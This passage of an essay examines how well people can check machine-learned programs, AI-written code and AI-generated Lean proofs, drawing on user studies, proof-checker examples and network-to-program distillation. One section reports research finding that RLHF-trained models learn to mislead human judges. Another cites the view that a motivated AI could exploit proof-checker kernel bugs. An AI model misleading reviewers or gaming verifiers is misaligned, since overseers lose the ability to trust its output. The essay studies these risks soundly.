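In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it can serve as a small specification. Participants saw a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was correct and judge whether the assertion was also correct.

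One function checks whether any two numbers on a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion for it in Python. In plainer terms, it requires:

```
IF the function returns "true"
THEN the list must contain numbers x and y such that
    x is not equal to y
    AND x and y are closer together than the threshold
```

The condition that x differs from y prevents the code from comparing an entry with itself, but it also skips two separate entries that are equal. For the list 2, 2 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns "true", but the assertion wrongly raises an error. Only 17.6 percent of the participants who judged a faulty assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong.

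Overall, participants recognised 73.9 percent of correct assertions and 49.0 percent of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming or with assertions did not predict who would do better.

These rates imply that such a review would only modestly reduce the share of faulty assertions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 assertions are wrong. Reviewers with the same accuracy would accept 51 of the faulty assertions and 665 of the sound ones, so 7.1 percent of the accepted assertions would be faulty, down from 10 percent. They would also reject 235 sound assertions.

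Comments in plain English did not improve accuracy. Participants were less accurate with comments that left out part of what an assertion required than with exact comments, yet they were more confident with these incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). An incomplete description therefore seems able to raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy, which supports the concern about the name "adjacent" for Cigol's partial relation.

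People did much better when they could compare an assertion with the description piece by piece. One function tests three conditions, including that all its inputs are whole numbers, and 75 percent of those who saw a faulty assertion for it recognised the fault. In a follow-up study with ten programmers who thought aloud, one immediately noticed that the whole-number requirement was missing. A missing condition is easy to see if the description lists it. The error in requiring that x is not equal to y is harder to spot because the condition looks reasonable and fails only when two entries are equal.

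Some studies are more encouraging about people's ability to work with formal notation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at using an interface to interpret and write simple temporal-logic queries about a simulated car, although some ignored the constraints. Each query described a kind of behaviour to look for, so they did not have to consider everything that a specification would allow. *PAT-Agent* (2025) reports that people with an interactive tool for building formal models reached 99.6 percent accuracy on their assertions, significantly higher than a control group's. This is good evidence that tools can help people produce specifications, but the score does not measure whether they could find a fault in a specification someone else had written.

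### Seeing how a price is calculated

A person using a learned program usually sees one case at a time and has to decide whether to trust the answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether seeing the program's workings helps with this. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a learned formula. The simpler version used only two of an apartment's eight listed features:

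price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

The other version used all eight. Some participants saw the formula and its numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone priced the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), so they understood it best by the standard Muggleton and colleagues used for comprehensibility.

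The last apartment was a trap. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. Later experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on the unusual apartment |
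|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own prices before seeing any predictions | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the prediction first | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd number of bathrooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

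Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment. The warning's success fits this explanation, and so does the third experiment, in which people considered each apartment before they saw the formula. The harm was modest, about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the three experiments where it appeared. The participants were members of the public, and the formula had one particular weakness, so the result may not hold for experts or other kinds of program.

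Still, seeing the simple formula made people better at predicting its answers and, in most of these experiments, worse at correcting a bad answer. These are therefore separate abilities, although Michie had treated them as one.

The researchers themselves needed an apartment that the formula would misprice, and they could see from its numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms if nothing else changed. They write that this would have been harder with a hidden formula. They were examining the whole program for weaknesses before anyone relied on it, whereas the participants were estimating a price. This is one anecdote about the people who built the formula, but it suggests that readable programs help auditors more than users.

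### Rules that sound right to an expert

As a safeguard, many builders of expert systems in 1986 required a learned rule to be intelligible and plausible to someone who knew the subject. Bloomfield argued that this was a weak control. He started from Michie's reason for learning from examples, which was that experts cannot fully explain how they make decisions. If a doctor diagnoses patients largely by intuition, judging a written rule is a different task from the one she is good at.

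She would reject an obviously irrelevant attribute but might accept an equally irrelevant one that sounded medical. Bloomfield also worried that experts who supply examples and attributes start to think in the method's terms, and may tell the engineer what he wants to hear. He concluded that a rule's plausibility could be "primitive at best, and completely spurious at worst".

Bloomfield compared learned rules with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians accept the formula because they have proofs, not because it looks plausible or works for a cube. A rule learned from incomplete data has no comparable support. He therefore wanted experts to support a rule with deeper knowledge of the subject, and engineers to consider the consequences of wrong answers before deciding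 whether to use the method.

Part of this argument rests on the claim, which he took from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, that experts do not use rules. That claim is controversial, but the argument works without it, because an expert can be excellent at judging cases and still have no special ability to judge rules.

Michie's procedure partly addresses this. He wanted the expert to check a rule in her head as well as find it sensible. If she does this by imagining particular patients and working out what the rule implies for each, she is using the skill that makes her an expert. Kaufman and Murali's study of programmers thinking aloud provides some support. Of the programmers' 50 answers, 12 involved intuition, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through a case on which it failed.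 The numbers are small, and the programmers may have resorted to intuition for the hardest assertions, but working through cases looks safer than asking whether a rule sounds right.

Experts have also caught real errors this way. The radiologist who disputed the Covid diagnosis could compare the stated reasons with the X-ray. Shapiro's group quickly corrected their last errors, but only after using the table to find which positions to examine. Both times, readable reasons helped experts who also had independent evidence about a particular case.

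Michie said that experts commonly ask for measurements that later prove redundant, and he compared this to athletes' superstitions. So an expert's sense of what is relevant can be wrong even in her own subject. He also expected the expert to miss some errors when she approved a system. Once it was in use, customers would complain about faults in its reasoning, and the engineer would sit down with the expert again to remove them.

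For many products this is a reasonable way to work. But Bloomfield noted that some advocates had already proposed it for aircraft take-off and landing and for controlling nuclear power stations, where people might not report a fault until it had caused an accident.

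## Code and proofs written by language models

In 1984 Michie and Johnston expected that computers would have to write programs themselves. Many now do, though not by growing decision trees. A language model learns from huge amounts of text and code that people have written, and it can write new code on request in an ordinary programming language. The model is a table of weights that nobody can read, but its output is symbolic, usually with sensible names and comments in plain English.

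According to Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The Decoder had reported a factor of eight for the second quarter and called the real gain in productivity unclear. Other companies are also using models to write more of their code. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

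### Which of the old causes remain

Code written by language models avoids several problems that made learned programs hard to read in the 1980s. Expert-Ease could not compare X with Y, so it had to cover a diagonal line with rectangles, but a language model can write `x == y`. It can also use almost any concept that people have put into words, so nobody has to work out 49 attributes first. Ordinary code can join conditions with "or" and call one function from many places, which avoids the copied branches in ID3's trees. Cigol prompted its user to name `p39`, whereas a language model supplies a name itself.

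The name may still fit better than the definition, as "adjacent" did. Suppose that a model writes this function in Python:

```
def is_adult(birth_date, today):
    """Return True if the person is at least 18 years old."""
    age_in_days = (today - birth_date).days
    return age_in_days >= 18 * 365
```

The function ignores leap days. Eighteen years normally contain four or five of them, so it treats people as adults four or five days too early, even though its name and comment are clear and its arithmetic looks reasonable. A test on 300 people of random ages between 0 and 80 would have about a 95 percent chance of missing the error. The comment is in effect a specification, so a reader who approves of it has validated the specification without verifying the code.

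The comment also leaves some questions unanswered, such as when someone born on 29 February comes of age, or which time zone to use for today's date. If the person who asked for the function didn't mention these, the code will still handle them in some way, and a reader may never notice that there was a choice. Clancey found the same fault in MYCIN, whose developers had not recorded why the order of some clauses mattered.

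The volume of code to check has become a much bigger problem. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, wrote in January 2026 that he had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have had less than 18 minutes for each of the 27. At that volume, people either read only a small part of the code or rely on machines to check it.

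### Reviewing code, and learning to

Careful reading would also miss some errors. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study missed about half of the faulty assertions they judged. They were judging single assertions about short functions, so reviewers who face hundreds of changed lines may well miss a larger share of errors.

Programmers have usually learned to review code by writing and debugging it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the controlled experiments on learning with AI, which repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate performance while their later performance without help stays the same or gets worse. The outcome depends a lot on how the interaction is designed. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents similarly improved productivity but harmed understanding.

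*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with logic puzzles. Participants first solved puzzles alone, then could ask a simulated AI for help, and finally worked alone again. When help was cheaper, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But participants chose when to ask, so some of the difference may be due to who asked rather than the effect of the help.

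*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study outside the laboratory, used the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern that suggests someone is using AI in place of practice. Among most users, a stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case among people linked to the teams for two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to perform better when working without AI. The researchers think contests without AI select the people who learn from it and exclude those who let it do the work. The records can't prove this, but they suggest that two people can produce the same AI-assisted code and differ greatly in what they know.

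*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers, most of whom said that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some had made rules for themselves, such as "I don't use any function I haven't understood the reason for." In 12 of the 13 accounts, the developer no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about the project's conventions, architecture and business rules, which are largely questions about what the code should do.

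### Rewarding approval or correctness

A language model's training can also affect how hard its mistakes are to find. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the answers they approve of more likely. If the judges overlook certain mistakes, training rewards those mistakes too. Wen and colleagues concluded in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that a model trained this way can learn to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them even when it is wrong.

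They also tried rewarding correctness alone. In the programming task, a program earned the reward only if it passed every automatic test. The model's answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In a second task, question answering, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had done nothing to improve them, and people tended to answer that they were unsure. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect could be quite different now. Still, neither reward favors output whose mistakes are easy to see, which is what a reviewer needs.

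Correct results that nobody can read have since appeared on a large scale in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, but she found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without help from AI. Many citations were irrelevant, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to piece together two basic claims from all over the text.

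She was in a similar position to Michie's chess master, but she could say what was wrong with the paper and ask a machine about it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. People do not necessarily learn from a better-written version, as the language models' explanations of circuits showed in 2025.

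### What a proof checker confirms

Aaronson was nevertheless fairly sure that the Unique Games proof was correct, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. To use Lean, someone writes definitions and a statement in a formal language, and a person or a machine supplies a proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

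A short example shows what is left for people to read. The first line below defines a program, and the rest states and proves something about it:

```
def mySort (numbers : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (numbers : List Nat) :
    (mySort numbers).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that `mySort` returns a list in ascending order, whatever list of numbers it receives. The proof is valid, but the program discards all the numbers and returns an empty list, which is in ascending order because it has nothing in it. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same numbers as the original list. A reader would not find this omission by studying the proof, which is only the last few symbols. They have to read the theorem's statement and ask what else would satisfy it, a question that Siu's participants often failed to pursue.

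Gasarch thinks the main risk with Lean is that it may verify a different theorem from the one people intended. He also cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that one formal version of a proof does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. A person could then understand the ordinary-language proof and still not know why the formal one works.

A proof checker saves readers the most work when the proof is long and the statement is short. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take 201 days. The statement of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis fits into one sentence, although a reader also has to check the definitions behind its terms.

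The proof checker's kernel must also be correct. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that kernel bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1 in the past. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this was happening. No AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. People can also repeat a proof in a second checker with a different kernel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* for a result that Claude helped to find.

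### Tao's digestion of a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, points that are close enough together always have different results. The conjecture was that no two points anywhere could then have the same result, so that one could always reverse the map. The counterexample, which Alpöge announced in July 2026, takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to these three:

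```
first:    (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second:   y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third:    2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the result (−1/4, 0, 0). A good school student could check both claims. At the second point, for instance, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

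So nobody needed an explanation to be sure of the result, but Terence Tao wanted one. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he wrote that the example looked like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained terms of any degree up to 18, and all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant had to be zero (Tao prints 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329). Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

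Tao's explanation starts with something familiar, the multiplication of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q in two variables *s* and *t*:

(as + bt)(cs² + dst + et²)

The product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic Q is a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors L₁, L₂ and L₃ can be split into such a pair in three ways: L₁ and L₂L₃, L₂ and L₁L₃, or L₃ and L₁L₂. These pairs all have the same product, which is the kind of collision that a counterexample needs. Pairs that are close together don't collide, provided that L and Q have no root in common, because someone who knows the product and roughly where L's root was can tell which of the three roots belongs to L.

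Two things remain to be settled. Doubling L and halving Q does not change the product, so Tao fixes their scale with an equation that also keeps their roots apart:

a²e − abd + cb² = 1

He then considers only cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1, which means that

ad + bc = 1

Five unknowns with two equations leave three dimensions, the right number for the counterexample. But Tao still has to describe all the solutions with three numbers that can take any values, using only polynomials. If *a* is not zero, the equations determine *d* and *e* from the other three. If *a* is zero, they reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, which force both *b* and *c* to be 1. In the notation of the counterexample, he covers both cases at once with

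a = x,  b = 1 + xy,  c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

and *d* and *e* then turn out to be polynomials too. The repeated 1 + xy in the counterexample is simply *b*. The map's three results are the cubic's other coefficients, two of them doubled. The result (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

and the three colliding points are its three factorings:

| Point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
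| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

This gives a way to produce more collisions, though it makes the result no more certain. For example, the cubic st(s − t) leads to the points (0, −2, −16), (−1, 1, 5) and (1, −2, 8), which all map to (0, −2, 0). Someone who had only verified the original three points would have no obvious way to find these.

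Explanations can also be incomplete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which products of the variables appear in the counterexample but leave its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction also produces the coefficients, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason why fixing the coefficient of s²t works.

### A faster way to find the cheapest network

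The minimum spanning tree of a network is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all its points. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that always finds it in time proportional to the network's size, without random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, presented one in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify the AI's treatment carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

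A computer can check part of this result by running the program on a network and using a second program to test its output. A tree that connects all the points is the cheapest one if no unused link costs less than a link on the route it would bypass. But no number of runs can show that the method is fast on every network, which requires a proof. The three researchers read and reworked theirs.

In one project, a person's understanding of part of a machine's work led to a better result. A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is partly about how many questions someone must ask about a network of *n* points to confirm that a cut is minimum. The author had a proof that roughly n³ᐟ² questions are enough if every two points have a link. GPT-6 Astra extended this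 to all networks and, as part of its argument, devised a short certificate for the largest flow between two points. The author noticed the certificate and suggested using it within a framework by Li and Panigrahi. Astra then found the remaining argument, which reduced the number of questions to roughly n log² n.

### From a Lean certificate to an exposition

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

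f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of an input is the change in *f* when that input flips, squared and averaged over all sixteen cases. It is 0.25 for x₄, 0.01 for x₃, and 0.02 for each of the other two. The variance *v* of *f* is 0.0725, and its degree *d* is 2. The conjecture is that some input always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many inputs there are.

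Those last few words are easy to lose in a formal statement. Compare these two versions, which differ only in the order of two phrases:

```
conjecture:    there is a power k such that, for every number of inputs n,
               every such polynomial has an input with
               influence at least (v/d)^k

easy version:  for every number of inputs n, there is a power k such that
               every such polynomial has an input with
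               influence at least (v/d)^k
```

In the second version, *k* may grow with *n*, which makes the statement easy to prove. The influences always add up to at least 4v (here the sum is 0.30 and 4v is 0.29), so the largest is at least 4v/n, and (v/d)ᵏ is smaller than that when *k* is large enough. Lean would accept a proof of either version, so a person who wants to know whether the conjecture is true must check which version was proved.

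A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. Lean accepted the proof, and the system then improved the result twice. Four researchers who had proved a special case a few months earlier, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, worked to understand the proof with some help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises it into four main steps and relates each to earlier work. The paper proves a weaker bound than the original proof in order to make the main ideas clearer.

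In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had reviewed and understood it. The expert review adds some protection against a wrong formal statement, because experts would probably notice if the steps proved an easier theorem. Aaronson had reason to want both checks, since in 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof of the same conjecture that turned out to be wrong.

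### Whether anyone needs to understand verified work

One view is that machine checking makes human understanding optional, because people have always relied on theorems and programs they have not studied, and a checker is a better reason to do so than a stranger's reputation. Aaronson considers a Lean certificate well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Yuen writes that when OpenAI's system proved a theorem he had wanted to prove since 2016, he presumed the result was correct before going through the proof, partly because he had heard of a Lean version. An expert given 372 results at once, or 17.4 million lines of Lean, seems to have little choice at first but to presume the same.

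This view seems right about the truth of a statement that people have read and understood. The Jacobian counterexample was already correct before Tao digested it. But the view applies poorly to most software. Mathematicians had discussed the exact wording of these conjectures for years before a machine proved them, whereas the specification for a new payroll system may be weeks old and hundreds of pages long, and a language model may have written that too. Proving that the code meets the specification would catch the leap-day error in `is_adult`, but would not settle when someone born on 29 February comes of age. The experiments on reading specifications also suggest that people are poor at noticing requirements that a formal statement leaves out.

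The opposing view is that people still need to understand verified work to repair it and reuse its ideas. The argument about repair is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. If a requirement changes, a language model can rewrite both the program and its proof, and a checker can confirm the new version without anyone understanding the old one. Understanding matters more when a verified system causes harm and nobody knows which requirement was missing, because somebody then has to work out what the program did and decide what it should have done. The mathematical results of 2026 can't show how often this will happen, since theorems don't get new requirements after publication.

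The minimum cut result is better evidence for reuse, because the author describes a person recognising how part of the machine's proof could be used. But this is only one case, and the machine supplied the next argument. Machines can reuse ideas too. After the first complete proof, PSI's developers set their system to work on related open problems, and it improved the original theorem twice in the process. Whether people will keep contributing at this stage may depend on how quickly they can absorb new proofs. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof for themselves and won't be satisfied until they have.

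## Turning neural networks into readable programs

A proof checker can verify code that a language model writes, but the model itself is still a table of weights. Some researchers want to replace such networks with programs that a computer, and perhaps a person, can check. They usually train a network on the task first, because networks learn well, and then try to turn the trained network into a program.

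### Training a tree to imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network that controls something, such as the paddle in the video game Pong. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each situation together with the network's move.
2. A standard tree learner builds a tree from these records.
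3. The tree plays the next games. VIPER records the situations that come up, together with the move the network would have made in each.
4. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones, builds another tree and returns to step 3. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because a small mistake by the tree may lead to situations that never arise in the network's own games, so records of those games contain no examples of how to recover.

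A copy that matches more of the network's moves can still earn less reward. Bastani and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a corridor. The largest reward is behind a door just before the left end, a slightly smaller one is at the right end, and there is nothing at the left end itself. The network walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door and earns nothing, while one that always walks right earns nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

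VIPER therefore weights each situation *s* by how much depends on the move:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network plays on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if it makes move *a* first. When the ball is far away, the network's own move might be worth 10 and the worst move 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the two might be worth 10 and 5. The weight is then 5, so the tree learner is given that situation fifty times as often.

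On Atari's version of Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for an older method without the weights. Other tasks needed much smaller or much larger trees:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Make a simulated robot run ("half-cheetah") | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

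All of these trees are approximate copies, so a tree may make different moves from the network even when it scores as well. The Atari tree also does only part of the network's job, because the network works from the screen image, while the tree needs other software to supply numbers such as the ball's position and speed.

The chess tree that baffled Michie's master had 177 nodes. The Atari tree has more than four times as many, and the half-cheetah tree has 55 times as many. Much of the Atari tree's size only adds the last point to its score, since a tree with 127 nodes already scores 20 out of 21. Some of its size may also come from testing only one number at a time, because where the ball will land depends on its position and speed together. The tree has to approximate that combination, much as Expert-Ease covered a diagonal line with rectangles.

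*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system whose trees can test several features together. It reports that the trees match the neural networks' performance and that people can explain and edit them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

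### A fault in a tree that played perfectly

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because a computer can check them quickly. In one check, they measured how far a situation in Atari Pong can change before the program's move changes. This took less than three seconds per situation for the tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds each for four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

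They also tried to prove that the 31-node tree never loses at simplified Pong. They wrote the rules of the game and the tree as one logical formula. Then they used a solver to search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and does not bounce back up within 40 steps. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found such a ball. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

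The network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault, though the researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults. They examined the failure and found a group of situations in which the tree made a clearly bad move. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver confirmed in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. As with Shapiro's last errors in the pawn ending, the readable program was easy to repair, but people needed a computer to find the fault.

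### Recovering code from a small network

VIPER copies what a network does without looking at how it does it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover the network's own procedure. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a small memory after each item. It has four steps:

1. Find the smallest network that does the task with 100 percent accuracy in a test.
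2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce the same answers, and MIPS looks for a tidy one.
3. Record the contents of the memory over many runs. If they fall into a few clusters or onto a regular grid, replace them with bits or whole numbers.
4. List how the memory changes with each input, search for the shortest formulas that fit the list, and put them into a loop in Python.

For example, suppose one number in the memory is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. All the gaps between these values are multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5*k* + 0.2, where *k* is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can then store *k* instead.

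A network that had learned to add binary numbers had a memory with four clusters, which MIPS turned into two bits. With plainer names, the program it produced is:

```
for each pair of binary digits, from right to left:
    digit = 1 if an odd number of (carry, first, second) are 1
    carry = 1 if at least two of (carry, first, second) are 1
```

This is the method for adding that children learn at school, in base two. Other programs are much harder to recognise. Here is one that MIPS extracted from another network, where `x` is the next number on a list:

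```
start:    a, b, c, d, e = 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
repeat:   a, b, c, d, e = c-b+190, b-c-d-e+x+480, b-e+8, e-b-x+472, a+b-e-187
          output 483 - d
```

It adds up the last five numbers on the list. It does so correctly, though it takes about a page of algebra to confirm this. When MIPS simplified the network's weights more thoroughly, it got a program that anyone who knows a little Python can follow:

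```
start:    a, b, c, d, e = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
repeat:   a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
          output a + b + c + d + e
```

Even so, the paper's collection of successful programs includes a version of the tangled one. It also includes a program that outputs 1 if two digits are both 1. One line of that program has six alternatives with four conditions each, although "first AND second" would do the whole task.

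MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks failed to learn, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but MIPS could not extract a program. It failed even on a network that kept track of the largest number so far using a memory of just one number. Sometimes noise in the memory put a few wrong entries on the list in step 4, so no simple formula fitted. Other networks used continuous quantities that MIPS could not turn into whole numbers. MIPS succeeded only on networks with a memory of at most seven numbers.

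A successful program does the task exactly, as far as tests can show. It does not have to match the network on unusual inputs, where the network may be wrong.

Michaud and colleagues also proved their addition program correct, after translating it by hand into Dafny, a language with software that checks programs against specifications. The proof covers only numbers with ten binary digits, although they wrote that the program "correctly adds *any* binary numbers" and co-author Max Tegmark described the result in similar terms in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A computer could test all of the pairs, since there are only about a million. The specification also limits the answer to ten digits, so it drops any final carry. For 1023 + 1 the program outputs 0, and Dafny accepts this because the specification gives 0 too. Computer arithmetic often works this way, but a reader who relied on the description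 in English would expect 1024.

### Forty thousand small programs

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that trees and rule lists are not interpretable in themselves, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact network. He also distinguished between following a program to one answer and understanding the whole program, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path to an answer. The half-cheetah tree has about 4,900 endpoints, but if its branches are of similar length, a reader needs only 12 or 13 tests to reach one of them.

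Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, turned Lipton's distinction into two measurements. They used the time a computer takes to make a decision with a program to estimate the effort of following it to one answer, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They used methods like VIPER's to make about 40,000 small programs that imitate networks on 16 control tasks and games. The programs were trees, linear formulas and small networks. They rewrote them as plain Python without loops, so that even a network became a list of sums.

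One of the programs they print drives a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With names in place of its symbols, it computes three scores and picks the action with the highest:

```
push left:   0.969 × position - 30.830 × speed + 0.575
coast:      -0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed - 0.63
push right: -0.763 × position +  8.237 × speed + 0.054
```

Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car moving right at speed 0.05 gets scores of −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.63, −1.66 and 0.02, so the program pushes left. A reader can do this arithmetic in a minute or two, but needs several more cases to see that the program mostly pushes the car the way it is already moving.

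Trees generally made each decision faster than networks, but a network could be smaller overall than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best trade-off between simplicity and performance for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong. On the landing task, programs could be made simpler up to a point without scoring worse. None of the programs solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which 180 numbers describe each situation, compared with 20 in Pong. The trees had at most a few hundred nodes, so larger ones might have done better.

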